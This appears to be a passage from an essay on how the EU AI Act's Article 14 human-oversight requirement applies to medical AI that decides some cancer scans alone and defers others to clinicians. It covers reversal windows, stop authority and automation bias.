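A delegation flow may satisfy this even for the 800 scans that no clinician reads, because the article requires people to oversee the system but does not require them to approve every result. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for all high-risk systems if they had wanted a person to confirm every output.

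On the other hand, overseers must be able to reject the system's output "in any particular situation". A clinician can't do that for a scan she never sees if the result goes straight into the patient's file. This duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", but clearing a patient of cancer is a serious decision, so it is harder to argue that no one needs the chance to intervene.

On the more plausible reading, a delegation flow can comply, but only if someone can oversee the cases the model keeps. The hospital could hold results for a day before releasing them, let staff open and reverse any of them, and give a named person the monitoring data and the authority to stop the model. The clinician who reads the deferred scans would not provide this oversight just by reading them well, because she would not see what the model did with the others. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA,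 already has a guideline on Article 14, and the Commission is due to issue its own on how to apply this part of the Act. Data-protection law, which the Act leaves in force, also restricts some decisions that a machine makes alone.

Article 14 mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output, but not how people respond when the system gives none. A deferral message arguably counts as output that reviewers must be able to interpret correctly. If it doesn't, a hospital could reduce automation bias by hiding doubtful predictions, and its clinicians might still miss more tumours because of how they interpret the missing predictions.
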